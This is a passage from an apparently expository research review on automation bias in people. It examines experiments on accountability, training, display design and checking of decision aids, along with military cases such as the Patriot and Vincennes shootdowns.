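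The improvement may also have come from being given a goal rather than from accountability. Telling people that they must answer for accuracy tells them that accuracy is the goal, and people generally do better at whatever they have been told to aim for. The results for participants accountable for speed or tracking fit this explanation, because their goals competed with verification. The experiment had no group that was told to put accuracy first but did not expect to justify anything. The participants who answered for overall performance are some evidence against this explanation, since they improved without a single narrow target. But overall performance includes accuracy, so they too may have been responding to a reminder of what counted. An employer that can provide both the goal and the accountability may not care which one caused the improvement. The distinction matters if justification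 is expensive, because a clear instruction about priorities costs much less than an interview after every decision.

### A second person and a reminder to verify

Cockpits have two pilots, and many organisations require a second signature on important decisions. Psychologists had reason to think a second person might help, because people often perform better on tasks they know well when others are present. But people also tend to work less hard in a group, which could cancel that benefit. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

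She tested the question with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They performed the simulated flight tasks from the 1999 experiment over four trials, again with six chances for an omission error and six for a commission error. In each pair, the pilot operated the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also had a sheet of 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

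Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" significantly affected either kind of error. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) also reports that teams and people working alone were equally likely to miss events and to follow wrong instructions.

If the two members of each pair had checked independently, each with the overall 54% chance of accepting a wrong instruction, and either could have stopped it, both would have accepted about 29% of them. Commission errors would have fallen to about 1.8 out of six, and with 48 crews of each size the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop that large. The pairs therefore did not act as two independent checks. Perhaps each left the gauges to the other, or the co-pilot was absorbed in the multiplication,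 or he noticed a discrepancy too late for the pilot to act. The experiment did not distinguish these possibilities. It does suggest that a second reviewer adds little if he watches the same display at the same time, with other work to do and no power to act himself. A colleague who ranks the applicants before seeing the software's list provides a more independent check.

The failure of the prompt is less surprising. The prompt appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, so it did not show which ones needed checking. Most instructions were correct, so a student who checked when prompted would usually have found no error.

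### Teaching people about the bias

The same experiment compared three kinds of training, each given to 32 crews. In the ordinary version, the experimenters told students that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. In the second, they told students that they had to verify them. In the third, they also explained that people tend to rely too much on decision aids, described omission and commission errors, and told students how to avoid them.

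| Training | Average wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who had learned about the errors followed a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training, a result Skitka called preliminary but encouraging. The extra training had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because a student can avoid following a wrong instruction by checking one gauge when a message appears, but has to keep scanning without a prompt to catch an event the aid has missed, while most of his attention is on the joystick.

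The evidence is weaker than Skitka's report suggests. She gives a value of 12.80 for the *F* statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, but her own averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. A value that large would arise by chance only about three times in a hundred, so the advantage over ordinary training probably holds. She also reports that the students who had learned about the errors did better than those who were only ordered to verify, but that difference, 0.72 of an instruction, could be due to chance. It is unclear how much the explanation added to the order, or whether the order alone had any effect.

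The success of the training also doesn't show what caused the errors, because the experimenters warned students both against failing to check the aid and against following it when the gauges showed it was wrong. Trained students might have looked at the gauges more often or been more willing to believe what they saw.

NASA ran a companion simulation with professional pilots, who flew only in pairs, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, a 2001 study of two-pilot crews, Mosier and colleagues found that training about the bias did not produce the reliable improvement seen among students. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

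The student result and the review conflict less than they seem to. Students who had heard about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always right, so the training reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Pilots may also have had less to gain from a briefing, since cross-checking instruments is already part of their job. The 1998 pilots knew the rule about confirming a fire and broke it anyway, which suggests that experienced people seldom fail to check because they don't know they should. The students also took their test within minutes of the training, so the experiment does not show whether such a lesson would still have an effect after a month of using a mostly accurate system.

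A later study of recruitment found something similar to the student experiment. Kupfer and colleagues told some people who were selecting applicants about errors the system could make, and told others about their own responsibility for the decision. Those told about errors checked the applicants' data more intensively but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, those told about their responsibility did not. The researchers point out that responsibility is not the same as accountability. A person can be responsible for a task without ever being asked to explain how she did it. An employer that writes "the final decision rests with the recruiter" into its software has assigned responsibility for the decision without giving the recruiter any particular reason to expect to be asked about it.

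### Accountability in later experiments

Research on accountability and automation grew slowly after 2000. Wilkins searched the literature for a thesis in 2019 and found only two published studies, the experiment with 181 participants and one from 2017.

The 2017 experiment supports the earlier result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss asked 52 students to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was correct either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not accountable. The accountable students apparently relied less on advice that was often wrong. But if the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13 people. The result is also only indirect evidence about commission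 errors, because identification errors include mistakes that have nothing to do with following the aid.

Wilkins asked whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. In the earlier experiments the researcher was present, and people tend to comply with authority whether or not they expect to justify themselves. Forty students each played a 16-minute game in which they ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. Each side scored a point for every patient treated, and the student could lend doctors, nurses and surgeons to the agent, which lent staff back to a similar extent. Half the students had read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategy. The others believed that a hard drive had failed and that nobody was collecting data. An unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make the story convincing.

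The accountable students lent an average of 13.9 staff, compared with 9.25 for the others. The agent treated about five more patients as a result, and the students treated three fewer of their own. The combined total was 137.6 patients for the accountable students and 135.8 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The published version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), adds that accountable students took longer over their decisions but did not report a heavier workload or feel better prepared to justify what they had done.

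The agent never gave advice, so nobody in this game could make a commission error. The experiment is still relevant because accountability changed what people did without making the whole system measurably better. The students seem to have guessed what an interviewer would approve of and adjusted their behaviour to match. A recruiter held accountable in the same way might read the CVs more carefully or, if she has to defend only her departures from the software's ranking, follow that ranking more closely.

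Wilkins cites a review of the wider psychological literature, which found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know the views of the person who would question them. People who don't know what their questioner wants to hear can't simply provide it, so they have to prepare for objections from any direction, and the obvious way to do that is to look at the evidence. Most workplaces can't meet the second condition, because employees usually know what their managers think of the new software. Wilkins also notes that nobody had established how long the effect of accountability lasts, because the experiments were short.

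Recent work studies text written by AI rather than gauges. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* describes research by Khanh Bao Quang Le and colleagues on service employees who accept AI output without validating it, even when it contains errors. In a summary for SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, the team reports six experiments with more than 1,300 participants, including 160 service workers. They name a lack of accountability for monitoring as the main cause, ahead of overconfidence in AI or a lack of technical skill. People who knew that nobody would check their work were more likely to accept the output blindly.

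This agrees with the 2000 experiment's main point, that people check more when they are held accountable for checking. However, the research concerns people who fail to check the AI's output, so it is less informative about people who check it and then discount what they find. The older objection also still partly applies, because an employee who learns that someone will review how she monitors the AI also learns that monitoring is part of her job.

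Holding people accountable for the wrong outcome can give them a reason not to look. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. If an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations appeared to be purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. They seem to have avoided the explanations because they suspected what they would find and preferred not to know, rather than to save effort or because they were in awe of the AI.

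Chan also found a more innocent reason people leave explanations unread. In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through in advance how the explanation would combine with what they already knew. So even someone with every incentive to be right may leave contradictory information unread, because its value is hard to see before reading it.

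Researchers are still testing how much accountability matters relative to trust. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is the registration of an experiment, due to run until December 2027, on people's trust in an AI forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors.

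## 2001 to 2006: Time pressure, ready-made recommendations and Cummings on responsibility

The aid in Skitka's experiments told students which button to press. An aid could instead report only what is happening and leave the response to the user. This might reduce commission errors, because working out a response requires thinking about the situation, and the user may notice that something doesn't fit. A report is also easier to check than an instruction. If the hospital's software shows that applicant A has five years in intensive care, the recruiter can compare that with the CV. If it only ranks applicant A first, the recruiter has no specific fact to compare.

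### Status displays and command displays

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an early study in which 30 airline pilots used versions of a planning system that automated different amounts of the work. Such systems can fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and one remedy is to have a person work with the system and spot its failures. But the system's design influenced how the pilots explored the problem, and a ready-made route led some of them to accept a poor plan.

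Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, directly compared reports with instructions, using aircraft icing as the test case. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, explain that pilots find it hard to sense how ice changes an aircraft's handling, and that the sensors then in use mainly detected the ice rather than its effect on the aircraft.

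Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display that reported the icing condition, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of icing encounters. The rate was 18% with an accurate aid and 89% with an inaccurate one. Wing ice and tail ice require opposite responses, so following wrong advice can cause the stall the pilot is trying to avoid.

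An accurate aid therefore prevented about 12 stalls per 100 encounters, while an inaccurate one added about 59. If those rates held, the aid would cause more stalls than it prevented once it was wrong in more than about 17% of encounters (12 ÷ 71). That is close to the 20% implied by Skitka's experiment with students, although the tasks had little in common.

The unaided pilots avoided a stall in 70% of encounters, so although the effects of ice are hard to sense, the other signs were evidently good enough most of the time. Pilots given wrong advice therefore usually had something to check it against but made less use of it, which is why their mistakes can count as commission errors.

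Wrong information was especially harmful to performance with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, however, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did not replicate the difference between the two displays in a similar simulation.

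Rovira and colleagues (2007) found some support for it in a simulated military targeting task, in which accuracy fell from 89% to 70% when the aid's advice was wrong. When the aid was fairly reliable, its errors did more damage if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. When it was less reliable, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. People may follow a finished recommendation uncritically only if the aid has usually been right, but these experiments are too small to settle that. They show more clearly that wrong advice of either kind makes people perform worse.

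### Confidence values for individual cases

McGuirl and Sarter were mainly interested in a different problem, that users often know only how reliable an aid is overall, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of the easier two thirds of cases and 50% of the rest, or 80% overall. A pilot who knows only the overall figure has no reason to treat one piece of advice differently from another. If the display shows when the aid's confidence is low, the pilot can concentrate on checking the harder cases, where the aid is right only half the time.

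Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated confidence value. Those who saw the updated values had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to icing when that response wasn't working.

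The word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's experiment, where it appeared with every instruction. A confidence value varies from case to case, so it can show people where to look. It could also make a pilot give less weight to the aid's advice when that advice conflicts with what he has already seen. The improvement does not show which effect produced it. It also depends on the confidence values being accurate, because high confidence in a wrong answer gives people a reason not to check.

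### Cummings's argument

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied decision aids for military commanders. Her 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, concerned decisions under time pressure. In her 2006 article, Cummings added a moral argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Commanders face problems with many possible solutions and little time. They tend to accept the computer's solution, and then either don't search for contradictory information or disregard it.
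2. The computer comes to look like a legitimate authority, especially if it acts on its own and gives little feedback.
3. People shift responsibility for the result to the computer and feel less accountable for it themselves.
4. The interface also separates them from the people they may harm. The result is a "moral buffer", which lets them distance themselves from their own actions.

Cummings distinguishes the moral buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people switch off self-criticism to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is an object or process, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, that makes it less clear who is responsible. It can make disengagement easier, but the user doesn't have to intend anything wrong.

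### Deadlines and the use of automation

Cummings cites the 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that people follow computers too readily. She writes that 39 of 40 participants made commission errors and that they "almost always" followed incorrect directives. The figure is about right, since nearly every student with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, but "almost always" is wrong because the students followed 65% of these instructions on average. By overstating how often participants obeyed, Cummings makes the comparison with authority look stronger than the data allow.

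Cummings's laboratory later tested the effect of deadlines. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 16 people, mostly from MIT, assigned missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan, which would obey the fixed rules but usually not be the best available. Each participant had five minutes for each of two scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

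The odds that participants called on the automation were twice as high in the scenario with the late change, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.4. Neither overall performance nor the sequences of actions that the researchers used to detect a change of strategy differed significantly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people under pressure turn to automation more, but it does not show that they check it less. Because the plans were valid, asking for one was often sensible. The best result under time pressure came from a participant who considered the computer's plan good enough, then improved it by changing a pair of missiles.

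Time pressure also kept some people from using the automation. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been too rushed to think of it. In a more recent experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong AI advice more often, although it made the resulting errors larger. It is plausible that short deadlines cause commission errors, but there is less support for this than Cummings's article suggests.

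### The computer as an authority

Cummings's evidence that people treat computers as authorities is mostly indirect. She cites research on airline pilots who ask about their flight computer "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?", as if it had a will of its own. These questions show that the pilots are puzzled by the computer, but not necessarily that they defer to it.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite two experiments that address the point more directly. In one, a 1998 study, 84 students read advice that came with identical reasoning but was attributed either to a computer system or to a human adviser. They considered it more objective and rational when they thought it came from the computer.

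The other experiment, from 2024, used a game in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing that person's earlier choices. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These participants discounted evidence they had already assessed. This was not strictly a commission error, because nobody could know beforehand that cooperating was a mistake, but it shows that labelling advice as coming from an AI can make people more likely to follow it.

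### Shifting responsibility

There is also some evidence that people hand responsibility to a machine. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors. Cummings cites a study in which 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. However, someone who partly blames the computer may still blame themselves just as much.

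Cummings relies most on the accountability experiment of 2000, but leaves out that accountability reduced errors only when it covered overall performance or accuracy. This omission matters for military planning, where a planner may be accountable mainly for meeting the deadline. The experiment also did not test her claim that a computer reduces the accountability people feel, because the researchers added accountability and measured its effect on errors. To test her claim, researchers would have to give some people an aid and others none, then measure how responsible each group felt.

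Cummings recommends designing systems to involve as few people as possible in a decision, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly. But in Skitka's study, pairs did about as well as people working alone, so removing the second person would probably not have reduced errors.

Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that helps staff judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended using it only for consultation, and doctors generally regarded it as a good predictor for groups of patients, not for individuals. Cummings worries that overworked staff could come to trust its record of accuracy and follow its recommendations by default, and that they could then tell themselves the computer had decided to end life support. She cites no hospital where this happened.

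### Distance and Milgram's experiments

The idea of a moral buffer rests mainly on analogy. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", an actor who received none. Cummings reports that 35% of participants refused when the learner was out of sight and 70% when he was in view. The 70% comes from a version in which the participant had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate. When the learner was only in the same room, 60% refused. With either figure, participants were much less willing to hurt the learner when he was nearby.

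Cummings also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers have often refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost never refuse to fire from far away. She thinks a screen adds emotional distance to physical distance, and she criticises a missile planning tool for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, though she had no evidence that the dog changed anyone's decisions.

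Milgram's participants took orders from a person, with no computer advising them, and they believed they were hurting someone. The experiments are evidence about whether people are willing to cause harm, not about whether they look for or heed signs that an output is wrong. An officer willing to fire on an enemy from 1,000 miles away may still check carefully that the target is an enemy. Distance could make him less careful by making a mistake less vivid, but neither Milgram nor Grossman tested that.

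The decisions that concern Cummings also differ in how far the decision-maker is from the people affected. A missile planner never sees the target, while a doctor using APACHE may be standing beside the patient. If doctors also defer to the computer, something other than distance must be causing their deference.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Cummings begins her article with two military disasters. In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

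In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace the errors largely to the Army as an organisation. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to react quickly and trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft.

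That confirmation looks like a commission error, but the operators probably could not have used the contradictory information in ten seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues are inconsistent here. They treat the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias because the operators had noticed that some displays were incorrect, yet they exclude the Israeli targeting system Lavender because its analysts had no reasonable time to verify its output. Knowing that a display is unreliable does not tell an operator whether a particular aircraft is friendly. If the test is whether there was time to verify, the Patriot case probably belongs with Lavender, as a failure by those who decided how the system would be used.

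In the other disaster, in 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all of the nearly 300 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Cummings explains that the display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so the crew had to calculate it during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times.

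This was not a commission error, because the crew did not follow a wrong recommendation. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. Relying more on the computer might have saved the airliner. Navy training had also emphasised human judgement over the machine's, the opposite of the Army's approach with the Patriot. The case supports Cummings's point that poor displays can cause deaths, but not her argument that people surrender their judgement to computers.

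Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, go further and treat the shootdown as algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They write that the crew rejected the system's output. But people can reject only information they have taken in, and the 2024 account suggests that the crew looked at the output without recognising what it showed.

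### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues provide an experiment that Cummings lacked, on how soldiers respond to wrong advice from a computer. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In each round, they gave a first answer and then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to show whether the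 recommendation was right.

In those rounds, the cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds with correct advice, where this error was impossible. For rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated from the study's statistical model were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both are far below the 65% in Skitka's experiment, probably in part because participants in this study had to answer before they saw the recommendation.

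The researchers also report that cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The number of rounds makes this conclusion doubtful. With five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the 236 cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds. The researchers counted 516, so they appear to have included nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, and the rejection rates would be weak evidence of aversion.

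The lower error rate among cadets is more credible, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to advice. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of skill.

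The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used an AI chatbot. The cadets all came from one American institution, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. They were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. A better test would compare cadets before and after training, or train some of them and not others.

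More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned clearly towards agreeing. But participants' general beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds when the advice came from an AI and 6.1% when it came from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that people defer to a computer because it is a computer, at least when they have already given their own answer.

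Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate. Paying attention to such information is sensible, but here it could not help the cadets choose which advice to follow. McGuirl and Sarter's confidence values, by contrast, changed during the flight and helped pilots avoid stalls.

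The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an earlier survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn with 9,000 adults. It found that people who know almost nothing about a technology may reject it, those who know a little may be overconfident in it, and those who know more tend to judge it better. The evidence on actual knowledge is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. If the pattern is right, a short introduction to AI could make some soldiers more likely to follow wrong advice.

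### Whether deferring is wrong

Cummings describes how people might come to feel less responsible. Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether people act wrongly by deferring to a machine, regardless of how they feel about it. Their argument concerns people who follow the machine despite having seen contradictory evidence.

The first concern of Jovchevski and colleagues is autonomy, the ability to govern one's own actions. They imagine an experienced radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. She thinks it probably isn't, given its irregular, spiky edges and the patient's history of heavy smoking. But she discharges the patient because she considers the software more authoritative than herself. They argue that she is not governing her own conduct, because her action contradicts her belief about the patient.

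They acknowledge that this does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and reasonably thinks the software is better than she is, because her action is consistent with her beliefs. They reply that autonomy also requires the ability to revise those beliefs. If the software repeatedly overturns her correct judgements and her trust in it never falls, she may not be exercising that ability. A single mistake would not show this, and they do not specify how many would.

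They also partly blame organisations. If a hospital requires a long justification for every departure from the software, its doctors may gradually stop feeling entitled to decide. This resembles the shift of responsibility that Cummings describes, but in this account managers play a larger part in causing it.

The second concern is the duty to exercise human judgement when lives are at stake. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot appreciate the worth of a human life, so a person should take part in any decision to kill. Jovchevski and colleagues add that the person's presence is not enough. An officer who saw evidence that a target was civilian, but approved the attack because the system is usually right, based his decision on the system's reliability instead of on the people he might kill. They consider this more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system,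 because the officer was there to prevent it.

The distinction between the two kinds of reason is less sharp than this suggests. If a system is right 99 times in 100, its output is evidence about the target, and an officer who overrules it on weaker evidence may kill more people. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be rational when a system is much more accurate than people and people cannot check its output in a reasonable time. They also allow the officer to follow the output after weighing the evidence in that case. So their objection is strongest against someone who understood a specific reason to doubt the output and let the system's general record override it without further thought.

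If an error is worse when a person approves it than when an autonomous weapon makes it alone, an army could avoid the worse kind by removing the person, which is the opposite of what the argument is meant to support. It would be more convincing to say that the officer failed in a duty the machine never had, without ranking the two outcomes.

An operator's duty also covers only part of the decision. Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that analysts using Lavender had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the commanders had decided how much risk of a mistaken killing to tolerate before any analyst saw a name.

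## 2008 to 2012: Recording what operators inspect before they accept a diagnosis

People who follow wrong advice have made a mistake, but they may still have checked as often as was sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, made this argument in 2000. If a system seldom fails and its operator has other work, checking it only rarely may be the best use of his time, and he can miss an occasional failure without having been careless. To call such behaviour complacent, they wrote, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

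If Moray and Inagaki are right, researchers cannot infer complacency from an error alone. They need a standard for how much checking is enough, which Moray and Inagaki called "eutactic" monitoring, and a record of how much the person checked.

### When checking is worth its cost

A simple rule expresses the objection. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when:

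*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check catches half of the aid's errors, an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 units, and the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 2 units. Checking is then worthwhile only if the aid is wrong in more than 4% of cases. At an error rate of 6%, a check prevents an average loss of 3 units, but at 2% it prevents an average loss of only 1.

Over 100 cases with the 2% aid, someone who never checks makes two errors, which cost 200. Someone who always checks still makes one error, which costs 100, and spends 200 on checking, for a total of 300. The person who never checks has the lower total cost despite making twice as many commission errors.

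The rule leaves out some effects of checking. People who check may overrule correct output, and they may have to redo the work after finding an error. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of users who solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it, counts correcting a wrong answer as part of the effort of verification. Checking also teaches the user how often the aid is wrong. Someone who never checks may not notice that the error rate has risen from 2% to 6%.

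The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The hospital recruiter spends her own time checking, while a wrong ranking mostly harms the rejected applicant and the hospital. If she bears only 10 of the loss of 100, a check on the 6% aid is worth 0.3 to her and takes effort she values at 2. Checking is then not in her own interest, although the hospital and the applicant have good reason to want her to do it.

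### A simulation that recorded every reading

Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and his colleagues ran a series of experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, a decision aid displays a diagnosis, and the participant has to choose a repair. The right repair fixes the fault after 60 seconds, but the warning light stays red after a wrong one. Meanwhile, the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

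Participants can verify the diagnosis from tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the recent past. Each is hidden until they click on it, and then stays visible for only ten seconds. The computer logs every click.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings someone would need to confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The easiest faults required two readings and others three or four. The hardest required two readings and two control actions, because only the system's response could distinguish between two possible faults. A participant who opened two of three required readings before ordering the repair had completed 67% of the check.

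In the 2000 accountability experiment, researchers counted how often participants opened a second screen. The Berlin log also showed whether participants opened the particular readings that contradicted the aid.

### Training people with failures

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training, while others only heard that it might fail. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test that followed. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others.

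In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion study from the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked whether the kind of failure people experience matters. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following instructions. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training. In the test, the aid missed two faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault.

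People who experienced missed alarms in training learned to watch for them. At the first unannounced fault in the test, 80% of those who had only received the warning made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. At the second, the rates were 22% and 18%. Apparently, the first group had learned to watch for missed alarms after a single miss during the test.

The training did not reduce commission errors. After one student was excluded, 17 of 23 participants (74%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, split almost equally between the two groups. Later accounts give 18 of 24 (75%), apparently because they count everyone recruited.

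Bahner and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment that found the reverse. False diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more carefully, but not to look at the system more often while the aid was silent. People seem to judge each of an aid's functions separately. A recruiter whose software once missed an expired licence may start checking licences but still trust the ranking.

For the same reason, a general warning that software makes mistakes may do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people use AI advice, describes targeted information as more promising. It cites research in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail improved both error checking and appropriate reliance in three domains.

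The companion study also gives some evidence that the students who made commission errors had been checking too little beforehand. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. During those faults, the students who later accepted its wrong diagnosis opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later caught it opened 89%. Only six students caught the mistake, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

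About 80% of the students who made the error had not opened every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. The other 20%, probably three people, had opened all of them.

### Opening every reading and still accepting the diagnosis

That minority became a majority in the first experiment of the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues. They trained 56 engineering students in one long session and tested them on another day. Fourteen students worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one of three aids with different levels of automation. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in the main session and then a wrong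 one.

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not too difficult to diagnose. If the aid had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur in about one in 80 experiments.

The level of automation made little difference to the number of errors. Six students accepted the wrong diagnosis from the aid that gave only a diagnosis, seven from the aid that also listed actions, and five from the aid that carried them out. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the results don't support the idea that an aid is safer if it leaves the response to the user.

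Eleven of the 18 students had opened all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. On the most favourable assumption, that all 24 students who caught the mistake had also checked completely, 11 of 35 complete checks (31%) failed. In the checking rule, *d* was therefore at most 69% for trained people who looked at everything relevant.

The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who later caught its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, the students who caught the mistake slowed down and the others did not. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the others had probably kept opening the readings out of routine but had stopped paying attention to what they showed.

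The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it, because a student who noticed the contradiction and immediately dismissed it would not have slowed down either. Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that the data were not conclusive and ran a second experiment to find out what information people had taken in.

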